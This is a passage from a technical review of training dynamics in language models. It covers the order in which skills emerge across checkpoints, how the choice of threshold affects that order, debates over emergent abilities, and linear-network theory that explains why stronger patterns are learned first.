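*What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues' study of 91 small tasks, is the broadest comparison. They tested their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills appear in a stable order across models, with combined skills appearing after their components. They used about 20 checkpoints from each model. The models have 410 million to 13 billion parameters and come from four families: OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 (Amber and CrystalCoder) and Pythia.

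Models first learn to copy a string of letters. Soon after, they learn to do simple string operations such as changing a letter's case, to pick facts out of a short passage, and to resolve simple coreference, such as working out who "she" is in "Alice told Bob that she would be late". Inflection, basic logic, translation and facts such as capital cities come later. Multi-step arithmetic and more complex reasoning come last. The order of neighbouring skills isn't firm. For example, Liu and colleagues place simple coreference alongside copying in one summary of their results and after the string operations in another.

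When a task counted as learned at 80% correct, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. With 91 tasks and no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that a task's ranks in two models typically differ by about 16 places, compared with about 37 for unrelated orders. This is enough agreement to establish a broad order, but not to rank tasks that are close together in it.

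Similar ability seems to matter more than a shared developer or shared training text. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia-1.4B, which trained on different text, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The largest and smallest models had the lowest correlation, 0.64. This fits Choshen and colleagues' finding that models at the same loss do well on the same points of grammar.

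Liu and colleagues describe nine models in their text, but the table behind these figures includes a tenth, Pythia-2.8B. Without that model, the average over the remaining 36 pairs is about 0.82, so the discrepancy hardly matters. Their comparison of different rules uses only the nine models.

### How much repeat runs differ

Liu and colleagues had one run of each model, so they could not measure how much the order varies by chance. The best available evidence on this comes from the PolyPythias runs, where van der Wal and colleagues used linear probes to track seven kinds of information in the models' activations, including parts of speech, sentence structure, sentiment and topic. In nearly all runs, the probes' scores began to rise around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and most had levelled off by step 10,000 (21 billion). The curves from different model sizes had an average correlation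 of 0.99, but this is a weak test of order because curves that all rise in the same period will correlate strongly even if the skills are learned in a different order within it.

The runs differed more in their answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, κ between runs peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models begin by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably does not reflect shared knowledge. Later in training, runs with similar average scores answer partly different sets of questions correctly.

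They also sorted the checkpoints into five states according to statistics of the weights, such as their average size. In the models with up to 160 million parameters, different runs changed state at similar steps. At 410 million, the first change came at step 18,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even without the two abnormal runs. The timing may be less repeatable in larger models, but this evidence comes from only one size and one way of defining the states.

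Van der Wal and colleagues did not rank skills by when they were learned, so it is unknown how well two runs of the same model would agree on the order of the 91 tasks. If they agreed at about 0.85, then 0.81 between different models would be close to the best possible result.

### Fixed scores and shares of a model's best score

Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison under four rules for when a model has learned a task:

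| Rule | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% correct at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They attribute this to the relative threshold, which can be very low for a weak model. If a model names at most 10% of capitals correctly, it passes a threshold of half its best score at 5%, long before it can do the task. On this view, models become able to perform tasks in the same order, but the relative threshold obscures it. They add that a strong model may never meet a relative threshold, but that is impossible because any model with a best score above zero reaches every share of that score at some checkpoint.

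If unequal ability were the whole explanation, agreement should drop sharply between a weak model and a strong one, but hardly at all between two models of similar ability. The individual pairs only partly fit this prediction:

| Pair | 50% correct | 50% of best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Amber and Pythia-12B | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
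| Amber and CrystalCoder | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.72 | 0.09 |

The two small Pythia models still agree, and the very unequal pair in the last row does not, as expected. But agreement falls by 0.30 between the two larger OLMo 2 models, even though both are strong and come from the same family. It falls by even more between Amber and CrystalCoder, which have the same number of parameters.

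A relative threshold depends on a model's best score, which can change for reasons unrelated to when the model first became able to do the task. One unusually good checkpoint raises the threshold for the whole run, and Liu and colleagues note some instability in the curves of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Developers added code partway through CrystalCoder's training, which may have raised some of its best scores late in the run. The threshold also depends on how much of the training is measured. If a model scores 60% at 300 billion tokens and 90% at a trillion, half of its best score is 30% if measurement stops at 300 billion and 45% if it continues to a trillion. Howe at first dated copying by when a model reached half of its run's maximum, but switched to a fixed criterion because a late outlier in one set of Pythia checkpoints made that rule unusable.

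A model can pass a fixed threshold by luck. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 questions each, with two possible answers per question, so a model that guesses at random has a 39% chance of scoring above 50% on any one attempt. The 50% rule can therefore count these tasks as learned far too early. The stricter 80% rule largely avoids this.

### Tasks that a model never learns

Under a fixed threshold, some tasks never count as learned. Liu and colleagues assign all of these the same point in training, just after the end of the trillion tokens. If two models fail the same tasks, those tasks tie for last in both orders, which raises the correlation even if the models learn the other tasks in different orders.

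How much it rises is easy to calculate. Suppose there are n tasks, both models learn the same m of them, and the correlation among those m is r. Tied tasks share their average rank, and the correlation over all the tasks is

ρ = (B + rW) / (B + W)

where B = nm(n − m)/4 comes from the gap between learned and unlearned tasks, and W = m(m² − 1)/12 comes from the order among the learned ones. For 91 tasks:

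| Tasks that neither model learns | ρ if the other tasks are in unrelated orders | r needed for ρ = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Twelve is a plausible minimum, because twelve tasks end with a reversed word, such as turning "run" into "gninnur", and Liu and colleagues report that models usually scored zero on such compositions throughout training. The true number is probably higher for the small models.

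Placing all unlearned tasks in one final group almost certainly raises agreement between models that fail the same tasks, but it can't produce all of the agreement unless the models share a very large number of failures. The effect is smaller for models of unequal ability, because a task that only one of them learns is not ranked last for both. A shared failure can reasonably count as agreement about which tasks are hard, but it provides no evidence about the order in which models learn the other tasks.

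The same grouping may explain part of the difference between the rules. Under a relative threshold, a task with a best score of 5% gets its own date, which may depend on a single lucky answer, so tasks that would have shared last place are scattered through the order. Liu and colleagues do not report the correlation for only the tasks that both models learned, which would separate this effect from real disagreement. Their detailed comparisons list 93 to 107 tasks per pair, not 91, so it is unclear which tasks they included in the calculation.

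### A worked example

Suppose researchers test a larger and a smaller model on forming plurals and naming capitals. The following numbers are invented. Each cell gives accuracy, then the average loss on the correct answer in bits.

| Model and skill | 20B tokens | 40B | 60B | 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, plurals | 10%, 4.5 | 55%, 2.5 | 80%, 1.4 | 90%, 0.8 |
| Larger, capitals | 5%, 3.0 | 30%, 1.8 | 60%, 1.2 | 80%, 0.7 |
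| Smaller, plurals | 5%, 5.5 | 20%, 4.0 | 35%, 3.0 | 55%, 2.4 |
| Smaller, capitals | 5%, 4.0 | 12%, 3.0 | 16%, 2.3 | 20%, 1.9 |

Three rules give these dates:

| Rule | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% correct | Plurals at 40B, capitals at 60B | Plurals at 80B, capitals never |
| Half of own best accuracy | Plurals at 40B, capitals at 60B | Capitals at 40B, plurals at 60B |
| Loss below 2 bits | Capitals at 40B, plurals at 60B | Capitals at 80B, plurals never |

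Under the relative rule, the smaller model "learns" capitals at an accuracy of 12%, and the two models disagree about the order.

The loss gives a different order because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the right answer when it gets a question wrong. At 40 billion tokens, the larger model might have a loss of 0.5 bits on the 55% of plurals it gets right and 5 bits on the rest, which are irregular ones such as "children". The average is about 2.5 bits. For capitals, it might give the right city a probability of one quarter and another city slightly more, so it gets the question wrong but has a loss of only 2 bits.

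All the models share one order under the accuracy rule and the opposite order under the loss rule. So strong agreement between models does not show that an order is the only one, or the most meaningful one.

The order can flip even between two fixed thresholds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a score z that grows steadily with scale s, as z = a log s + b, while a test records only whether z exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded result jumps from fail to pass at

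s = e^((τ − b)/a)

Here s can also stand for training tokens. If the scores for two skills rise at different rates a, their curves cross at some point, and which skill counts as learned first depends on whether the threshold is above or below that crossing.

### Halfway points, peaks and probes

Studies of word learning often count a word as learned at the halfway point of a fitted curve. Chang and Bergen tracked the average surprisal of 611 common words in their four networks and fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to each word's values. They counted a word as learned when its curve crossed the point halfway between chance and the lowest surprisal the model reached for it.

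This rule is relative, so it has some of the problems above. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, chance is about 15 bits. A word with a best surprisal of 5 bits counts as learned at 10 bits, but one with a best of 11 bits counts as learned at 13, when the model gives it a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Fitting a curve reduces the influence of any single checkpoint and makes it possible to estimate when a word was learned between checkpoints. But a sigmoid can only rise or only fall, so it hides reversals like the LSTM's early decline on "lollipop".

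The n-gram studies count a statistic as learned when the model's predictions correlate best with n-gram probabilities. This peak marks when the predictions start to move away from the statistic, not when the model first acquires it. The model may keep improving its internal estimate after the peak, as the bigram subnetworks did for more than 2,000 steps. The method needs no threshold, but it works only for statistics that the model later goes beyond, so it can't date a skill such as arithmetic, where the goal is a perfect score.

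Probes tend to place learning earlier in training than tests of behaviour do, as they did for subject number in Pythia-6.9B. A study that uses probes for grammar but tests facts by having the model write them out will therefore tend to place grammar too early relative to facts.

### Does a skill really appear suddenly?

An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look abrupt. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small models and present in large ones. That debate mostly compares model sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently, then

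probability of a fully correct answer = p^L

If a model has an independent probability p of getting each token of a five-token answer right, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9 raises the probability of getting all five right from 3% to 33% to 59%. The expected number of correct tokens rises only from 2.5 to 4 to 4.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump with model size, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens needed correcting. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared when answers were scored by exact matching or by multiple choice with no partial credit.

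Liu and colleagues score by exact match, which affects the order in which skills appear to be learned as well as the apparent speed. A one-token answer reaches 50% accuracy when per-token accuracy is 0.5, but a five-token answer needs per-token accuracy of 0.87, so a skill with longer answers appears to be learned later even if the model improves equally fast on every token. Words in capitals often split into more tokens than lower-case words, which could make "RUNNING" appear later than "running" even if the model learns the two skills in the same way.

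Partial credit can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also argue that Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs still contain a large jump, since accuracy on some of the longer sums rises from below 10% to nearly 100% between the last two model sizes.

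Several later studies found abrupt changes without all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the right choice, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the model's probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the lengths of the words a model generates, changed abruptly at the same time.

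A model's exam score may jump without a sudden gain in knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model that already knew many of the answers would then improve on all of those questions at once, and the jump would mark when it learned the format rather than when it learned the facts.

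Zhao and colleagues also found that chance can determine whether a run learns a skill at all. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The runs still formed two groups when measured by the loss on each answer's worst token instead of accuracy.

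A similar split appeared among 80 copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each copy had its last attention layer and output layer reset to different random weights, and all were then trained further on news text with 10% MMLU questions. Some stayed near 0% on MMLU, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because they had learned to answer in the required format. All the copies came from one pretrained model, and the experiments compared model sizes and data mixtures, not when skills were learned. But if pretraining behaves similarly, a single run could learn such a skill much earlier or later than is typical.

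Berti and colleagues describe further results for and against sharp transitions. Sun and Wang examined two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Gu and colleagues varied model size and the share of fact-rich text in the training data, and found sharp changes in how many facts the models learned, even when they used loss as the measure. Krakauer and colleagues argue that no performance curve can settle the question, because the answer depends on whether the model has reorganised internally.

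Induction heads are the best example of an abrupt change with a known internal cause. The Pythia models' advantage on repeated text jumps during training, and the choice of score cannot explain the jump because that advantage is a smooth measure.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss

Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If a model learns a thousand skills at different times, and each abruptly lowers the loss on a different thousandth of the tokens, the average loss curve looks smooth.

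Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes without first choosing which skills to test. They separated the loss by example, then divided each example's loss among directions in which the weights moved. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of a direction b is roughly

(slope of the loss along b) × (movement of the weights along b)

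plus a correction for curvature. They chose the directions in which the loss curved most steeply, and grouped examples whose loss changed in a similar way along the same direction. They call the method POLCA.

POLCA was tested on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but didn't separate out the sums that require carrying a 1. At most about half of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in one group did. The average loss had levelled off by step 1,000, but 36% of the POLCA groups showed a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

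In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often corresponded to grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the final labels partly by hand.

The results suggest that a smooth loss curve can hide an ordered series of events, but they don't establish that the model's behaviour changed abruptly each time. The loss can fall sharply along one direction while rising along others, so that the loss on the example itself changes slowly. POLCA therefore dates part of a change in the weights, and that date may differ from when the model passes a test. The method also discards directions and examples whose loss rises, and it needs frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models.

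### What survives a change of criterion

Models match unigram statistics before bigram statistics whether researchers measure divergence, correlation or loss on artificial text. The results differ mainly in when the bigram stage ends. Copying appears early in both attention scores and smooth measures of behaviour, and it is the first of Liu and colleagues' tasks to reach a fixed threshold.

Two studies with very different rules for what counts as learned also found that inflection or other grammar generally came before factual knowledge. *Probing Across Time* counted a skill as learned once RoBERTa had made a certain share of its total improvement on that skill, while Liu and colleagues used fixed scores.

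Models still agree on the order, though less closely, when a task counts as learned once a model reaches half of its best score on it. The correlation between the two models' orders is significantly above zero in 34 of the 36 pairs. These tests probably overstate the evidence, since they treat the tasks as independent and many tasks share an operation such as translating from English to French.

The order is much less certain for skills that models learn at about the same time. For example, whether inflection comes before the meanings of single words depends on whether researchers track when representations stop changing or when they first match people's judgements. The measure also affects exactly when a skill seems to appear and how suddenly. A theory that correctly predicts that models learn plurals before capitals may therefore be right under only one way of scoring the tests.

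## Do the strongest patterns in the data come first?

Simple networks that start from small random weights and train by gradient descent learn the strongest patterns first, and a short formula gives when they learn each one. A pattern is strong if it accounts for a large share of the correlation between inputs and outputs. Researchers have found the same order in small transformers and in a close approximation to word2vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers. However, different starting weights, a reweighted loss or another update rule can remove or even reverse this order.

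### Splitting the data into modes

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. The network multiplies its input x by two tables of weights in turn:

prediction = W₂ × W₁ × x

A single table of weights could make the same predictions, because multiplying two tables gives another table. But the two designs learn differently, which makes the two-layer version a useful model of deeper networks.

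Here is a small data set based on their example, where 1 means that the item has the property:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into independent modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s measures its strength. The strongest mode in this table captures what all four items have in common (s = 2.65). The next separates animals from plants (s = 1.73). Of the two weaker modes (s = 1 each), one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose.

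### When the network learns each mode

Suppose that each mode passes through one weight p in the first layer and one weight q in the second. The network's current strength for that mode is u = pq, and its error is ½(s − u)². Gradient descent changes p at the rate q(s − u) and q at the rate p(s − u). If the two weights start out equal, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The growth rate contains u itself, because the gradient for each layer includes the other layer's weight. A mode with a tiny u therefore grows very slowly at first, then exponentially, and levels off as u approaches s. From a starting value u₀, the exact solution is a sigmoid:

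u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1) × e^(−2st))

Setting u to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

t ≈ (1/2s) × ln(s/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.001, modes of three different strengths have these times, in units that depend on the learning rate:

| Strength s | Half of final size | From 10% to 90% of final size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 to 2.45 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 |

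Each mode's rise is nearly over when the next mode's begins, so the loss falls in steps. When the strongest mode is half learned, the middle one has reached 3% of its final size and the weakest less than 1%.

A network with one layer has no such stages. Its strength u for a mode follows du/dt = s − u, where s is the final strength, so u starts growing at once. If u starts at zero, every mode reaches half its final strength at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. Strong modes grow faster than weak ones, but only in proportion to their final strength.

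### Broad categories before fine ones

In the table of animals and plants, the two-layer network is halfway through learning what all the items share at t = 1.49, the difference between animals and plants at t = 2.15, and the difference between the canary and the salmon at t = 3.45. Saxe and colleagues proved that the same order holds for tree-structured data, because broader distinctions have larger singular values than finer ones. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network similarly learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species.

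During training, the network makes mistakes that its data never contained. When the question is whether a salmon can fly, the two strongest modes each contribute +0.25 and the canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5. These add up to the correct answer of zero, but the network learns the negative part last, so with u₀ = 0.001 its answer rises to about 0.38 before it falls back. A one-layer network's answer never rises and falls like this. Language models also get worse at some tokens while their average loss falls, and learning stronger patterns first is one possible reason.

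The order depends on the size of the singular values, though, not on how broad the distinctions are. Saxe and colleagues also constructed data in which intermediate categories, such as birds and fish, differ especially sharply from one another. The intermediate distinctions then have the largest singular values, and the network learns them before the broader ones.

### From items and properties to words

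Word2vec's training increases the product of two words' vectors, or lists of numbers, if the words occur near each other and decreases it for random pairs. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the loss with a Taylor approximation and chose particular weights for the word pairs. The task then becomes one of matching the products of the vectors to a fixed table, whose entry for words i and j is

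M = (P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ × (P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)))

Here P(i,j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate frequencies. The entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they occur together three times as often as that, and −2 if they never do.

The patterns in this table follow the same formula as the modes above, with a different unit of time. A pattern of strength λ that starts at size u₀ reaches half its final size after a time of (1/λ) × ln(λ/u₀).

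Karkada and colleagues trained the model on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a vector of 200 numbers for each word. During training, the vectors spread out in one new direction at a time. The three strongest directions corresponded to biography (the nearest words were names such as Jones and Scott), government and geography. Much weaker directions, such as the hundredth, had no clear meaning.

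The theory assumes extremely small starting weights and exact gradients, but its predicted curves also closely matched training with random batches and word2vec's usual, larger starting weights. The original word2vec learned similar directions, with some mixing between them. It solved 68.0% of a set of word analogies, compared with 65.1% for the approximation. Vectors calculated directly from the table, without training, solved 66.3%.

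Strength in this model is separate from word frequency. Each entry depends on how much more or less often two words appear together than chance would predict, regardless of how common each word is. Biography is a strong pattern because a great many words take part in it. The result is good evidence that strength can determine the order of learning without raw frequency. But leaving out frequency also limits what the result implies for language models, which normally train on common words as often as they occur. Karkada and colleagues have no formula for the training path under most other weightings.

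*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studied next-word prediction, which is closer to what language models do. It assumed a network that could give each context any representation, and used a table that records whether each word ever follows each context. For artificial sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest direction in the table separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. With squared error, Saxe and colleagues' formula applies, so the network learns the strong directions first. With cross-entropy, the order was the same, but the directions' strengths kept growing instead of levelling off. Because the table ignores how often a word follows a context, it probably describes late training better than the early stage, when word frequencies dominate.

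### Why training pauses between steps

A saddle is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero although some small changes would lower the loss. Training slows down near a saddle and speeds up once it gets away. Varre and colleagues' work on n-grams explained the pauses in this way but not how training leaves them. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more complete account, which has three parts:

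1. A wide network contains the solutions of every narrower one. Setting a unit's weights to zero, for example, leaves a network that computes the same thing as one without that unit. If the gradient was zero in the narrow network, it is also zero in the wide one.
2. Units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time.
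3. Near a saddle, small departures from it grow at different speeds. If one grows much faster than the others, the network in effect gains one unit. It then approaches the best solution available with that number of units, which is usually another saddle.

On this account, a solution is simple if the network could express it with few units. A unit is an attention head in an attention layer, an image filter in a convolutional network, and an independent direction in a linear network. This definition does not depend on what networks learn first, but nobody can easily count how many heads a skill such as translation needs.

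The first two parts hold for deep networks in general. Zhang and colleagues analysed the third only in two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments, and it fails for some common designs, such as networks with the tanh function. These networks begin by using a single direction, but that does not make them equivalent to a network with one unit, so they need not reach the next saddle.

### The data and the starting weights both create stages

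In linear networks, the stages come from differences in strength between the data's modes. A mode of strength s initially grows in proportion to e^(st) in each layer, so the strongest mode grows fastest. If the weights start at 0.001 and the two strongest modes have strengths 4 and 2, the weaker mode's weight is only about 0.03 when the stronger mode's weight reaches 1. If all the modes are equally strong, the network learns them together after a single initial plateau.

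In simplified attention layers, stages can come from the starting weights instead. Each head's growth depends on the product of several of its own weights, and a stripped-down version of this process is

dv/dt = v², so v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009. At t = 99, the first has reached 1 and the second only 0.083. A difference of about 10% has become a factor of 12, even though both heads had the same data.

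Zhang and colleagues tested this distinction in simulations. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened those in attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in attention, because with more random draws, the largest starting values are closer together. Adding units to a linear network made almost no difference. So a plateau in a transformer's loss does not by itself show that the next pattern is much weaker than the last. The random starting weights may determine which head learns first and how long the plateau lasts, while the data still influence what that head learns.

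### Attention patterns of unequal importance

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) tested the effect of importance in one-layer transformers with ordinary attention and cross-entropy loss. In their artificial sequences, each token depends on the previous twelve, divided into three groups of four. The nearest group influences the next token most, and the farthest influences it least.

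At first, the model's three heads spread their attention evenly. By step 60, all three concentrated on the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The model's predictions followed the same order, coming close first to those of a model that could see only four previous tokens, then to those of one that could see eight, and finally to those of one that could see all twelve.

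This is the clearest evidence that strength itself affects the order. All three groups influence every token, so they are equally frequent, and the rule for using each group has the same form. Distance does not explain the order either, because when Yüksel and colleagues changed which positions were most important, the heads still began with the most important ones. When all the groups were equally important, the model learned one of them first, apparently by chance, and then the other two together.

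Starting weights mattered here too. When all the attention weights in a simplified version of the model started at exactly zero, the heads stayed identical and never learned more than one pattern. The amount of data also limited what the model learned, and with 600 training sequences it gave little attention to the least important group.

### How far the theory reaches

The timing formula assumes small starting weights. If u₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final size at 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10, so they overlap much more. If u₀ is 0.5, the weakest mode is already half learned at the start. Even some small starting weights fail to produce the sequence, according to the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025). In a linear network with six layers, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear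 Networks* (2026) found that noise from random batches slowed learning but did not change the order.

The exact solutions also assume squared error and inputs that are uncorrelated and equally common. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, on inputs that are correlated and differ in frequency. Learning one mode of a linear network does not help with the others, so the theory cannot describe tasks with the staircase property, in which learning the simple parts makes later ones easier to learn.

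However, a smooth loss curve is compatible with the theory. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses networks with very many modes. The network first finds the right directions while its loss stays flat, then learns the modes from strongest to weakest. By time t, it has learned those stronger than about ln(1/u₀)/(2t), so doubling the training time halves the strength of the weakest mode it has learned. With so many modes, the separate drops in loss merge into one continuous decline. The same may be true of language, which presumably has very many patterns of similar strength.

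### Changing the order without changing the data

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, 2026) trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. The network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits apart at step 183. When the loss weighted errors on each digit in inverse proportion to its frequency, all of these abilities improved together by step 70.

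A simplified model explains the change. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the strongest mode is √R times as strong as the weakest, and the network takes √R times as long to learn the weakest. For R = 10, weighting each class by the inverse square root of its frequency reduces this factor from 3.2 to 1.13, and with this weighting the factor stays below 1.42 for any R. The choice of digits also affected the timing. With the reweighted loss, 0 and 1 were easy from the start even when they were the rare classes, while 2 and 3 took longer.

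The experiment shows that the order depends on more than the examples, but this does not contradict the theory. Counting an error ten times has the same average effect on the gradient as showing the example ten times, so reweighting changes the pattern strengths that training acts on. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (2026) reports a related result for models that generate data by removing noise. The weight the loss gives to errors at each noise level affects which features these models learn and when.

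Changing the update rule is a stronger test, because it can alter the order while the data and the loss stay the same. Muon, a recent alternative to the widely used Adam, adjusts each update so that all its directions have about the same size. In a simplified version, p and q both grow at a constant rate, so u = t² and a mode is complete at t = √s. Modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 finish at t = 2, 1.41 and 1, so the weakest finishes first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared this with gradient descent, which learns the same modes one by one from the strongest down.

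Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in an image network. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct answer. With gradient descent, the network relied almost entirely on the digit for much of training. With Muon, it started using the pixel much earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the digit. Muon has been used to train language models, including DeepSeek-V4, but they did not test whether it changes when a language model learns grammar or facts.

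### Strength is more than frequency

For a context c and a next word w, the correlation that drives early learning in a linear network is

P(c, w) − P(c)P(w) = P(c) × (P(w given c) − P(w))

The first factor is how often the context occurs, and the second is how much it changes the probability of the word. Take some invented figures:

| Context and next word | Frequency of context | Probability of the word, without and with the context | Product |
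|---|---|---|---|
| "of", then "the" | 3% | 5%, 25% | 0.006 |
| "San", then "Francisco" | 0.01% | about 0%, 40% | 0.00004 |
| A comma, then "the" | 5% | 5%, 5% | 0 |

The comma is the most common context, but it contributes nothing because it doesn't help predict "the". "San" is an excellent predictor but is too rare to matter early. A mode combines many such entries, so a pattern shared by many words can be strong even if each word is rare. This may be why verb classes appeared before individual verbs in Jian and Manning's experiment.

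Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a similar rule for networks that learn several tasks at once. They rank each feature by its utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength within that task. Suppose one task makes up 75% of the data and another 25%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's main feature ranks first, with a utility of 0.75. The rare task's main feature ranks second, at 0.25, ahead of the common task's second feature at 0.19, so ranking by task frequency alone would give the wrong order.

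Under this rule, a complex task also takes more training or more units to learn fully, because its signal in this model is spread over many weak features. Huang and colleagues proved which features a network of a given size keeps, and they expect training to pick them up in the same order. When they added new tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

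Evidence from language models often can't show whether a pattern is learned early because it is strong or because it is frequent. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) found that models learn frequent tokens earlier than rare ones across the whole frequency range. Both explanations predict this, because a frequent token usually contributes more to the correlations in the text.

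Aoyama and colleagues' experiment on copying is harder to explain by strength. Rare, reliable repetition and common, unreliable repetition had the same strength when measured as a simple product of frequency and reliability, yet only the first produced induction heads. The theory of independent modes leaves out how an induction head's parts depend on one another. None of these studies calculates a strength from the training text for skills such as translation or arithmetic, so researchers cannot yet use the formula to predict when a language model will learn those skills.

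## Do formal measures of complexity predict the order?

Some formal measures of complexity predict the order of learning in some artificial languages, but none has worked everywhere researchers have tried it. Transformers often learn the simpler of two rules first, but in most of these experiments the simpler rule also lowers the loss more or produces stronger correlations, so simplicity may not be why they learn it first. Transformers learn some grammars level by level but others of the same depth all at once.

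### Five measures of complexity

Researchers can define five measures of complexity without looking at what networks learn first:

- Description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a million a's, but a million random letters have no description much shorter than the letters themselves.
- The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of grammar they need. A regular language, such as all strings with an even number of a's, needs only a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language, such as n a's followed by n b's, needs a counter with no upper limit. Adding n c's at the end makes the language context-sensitive, which is a higher class.
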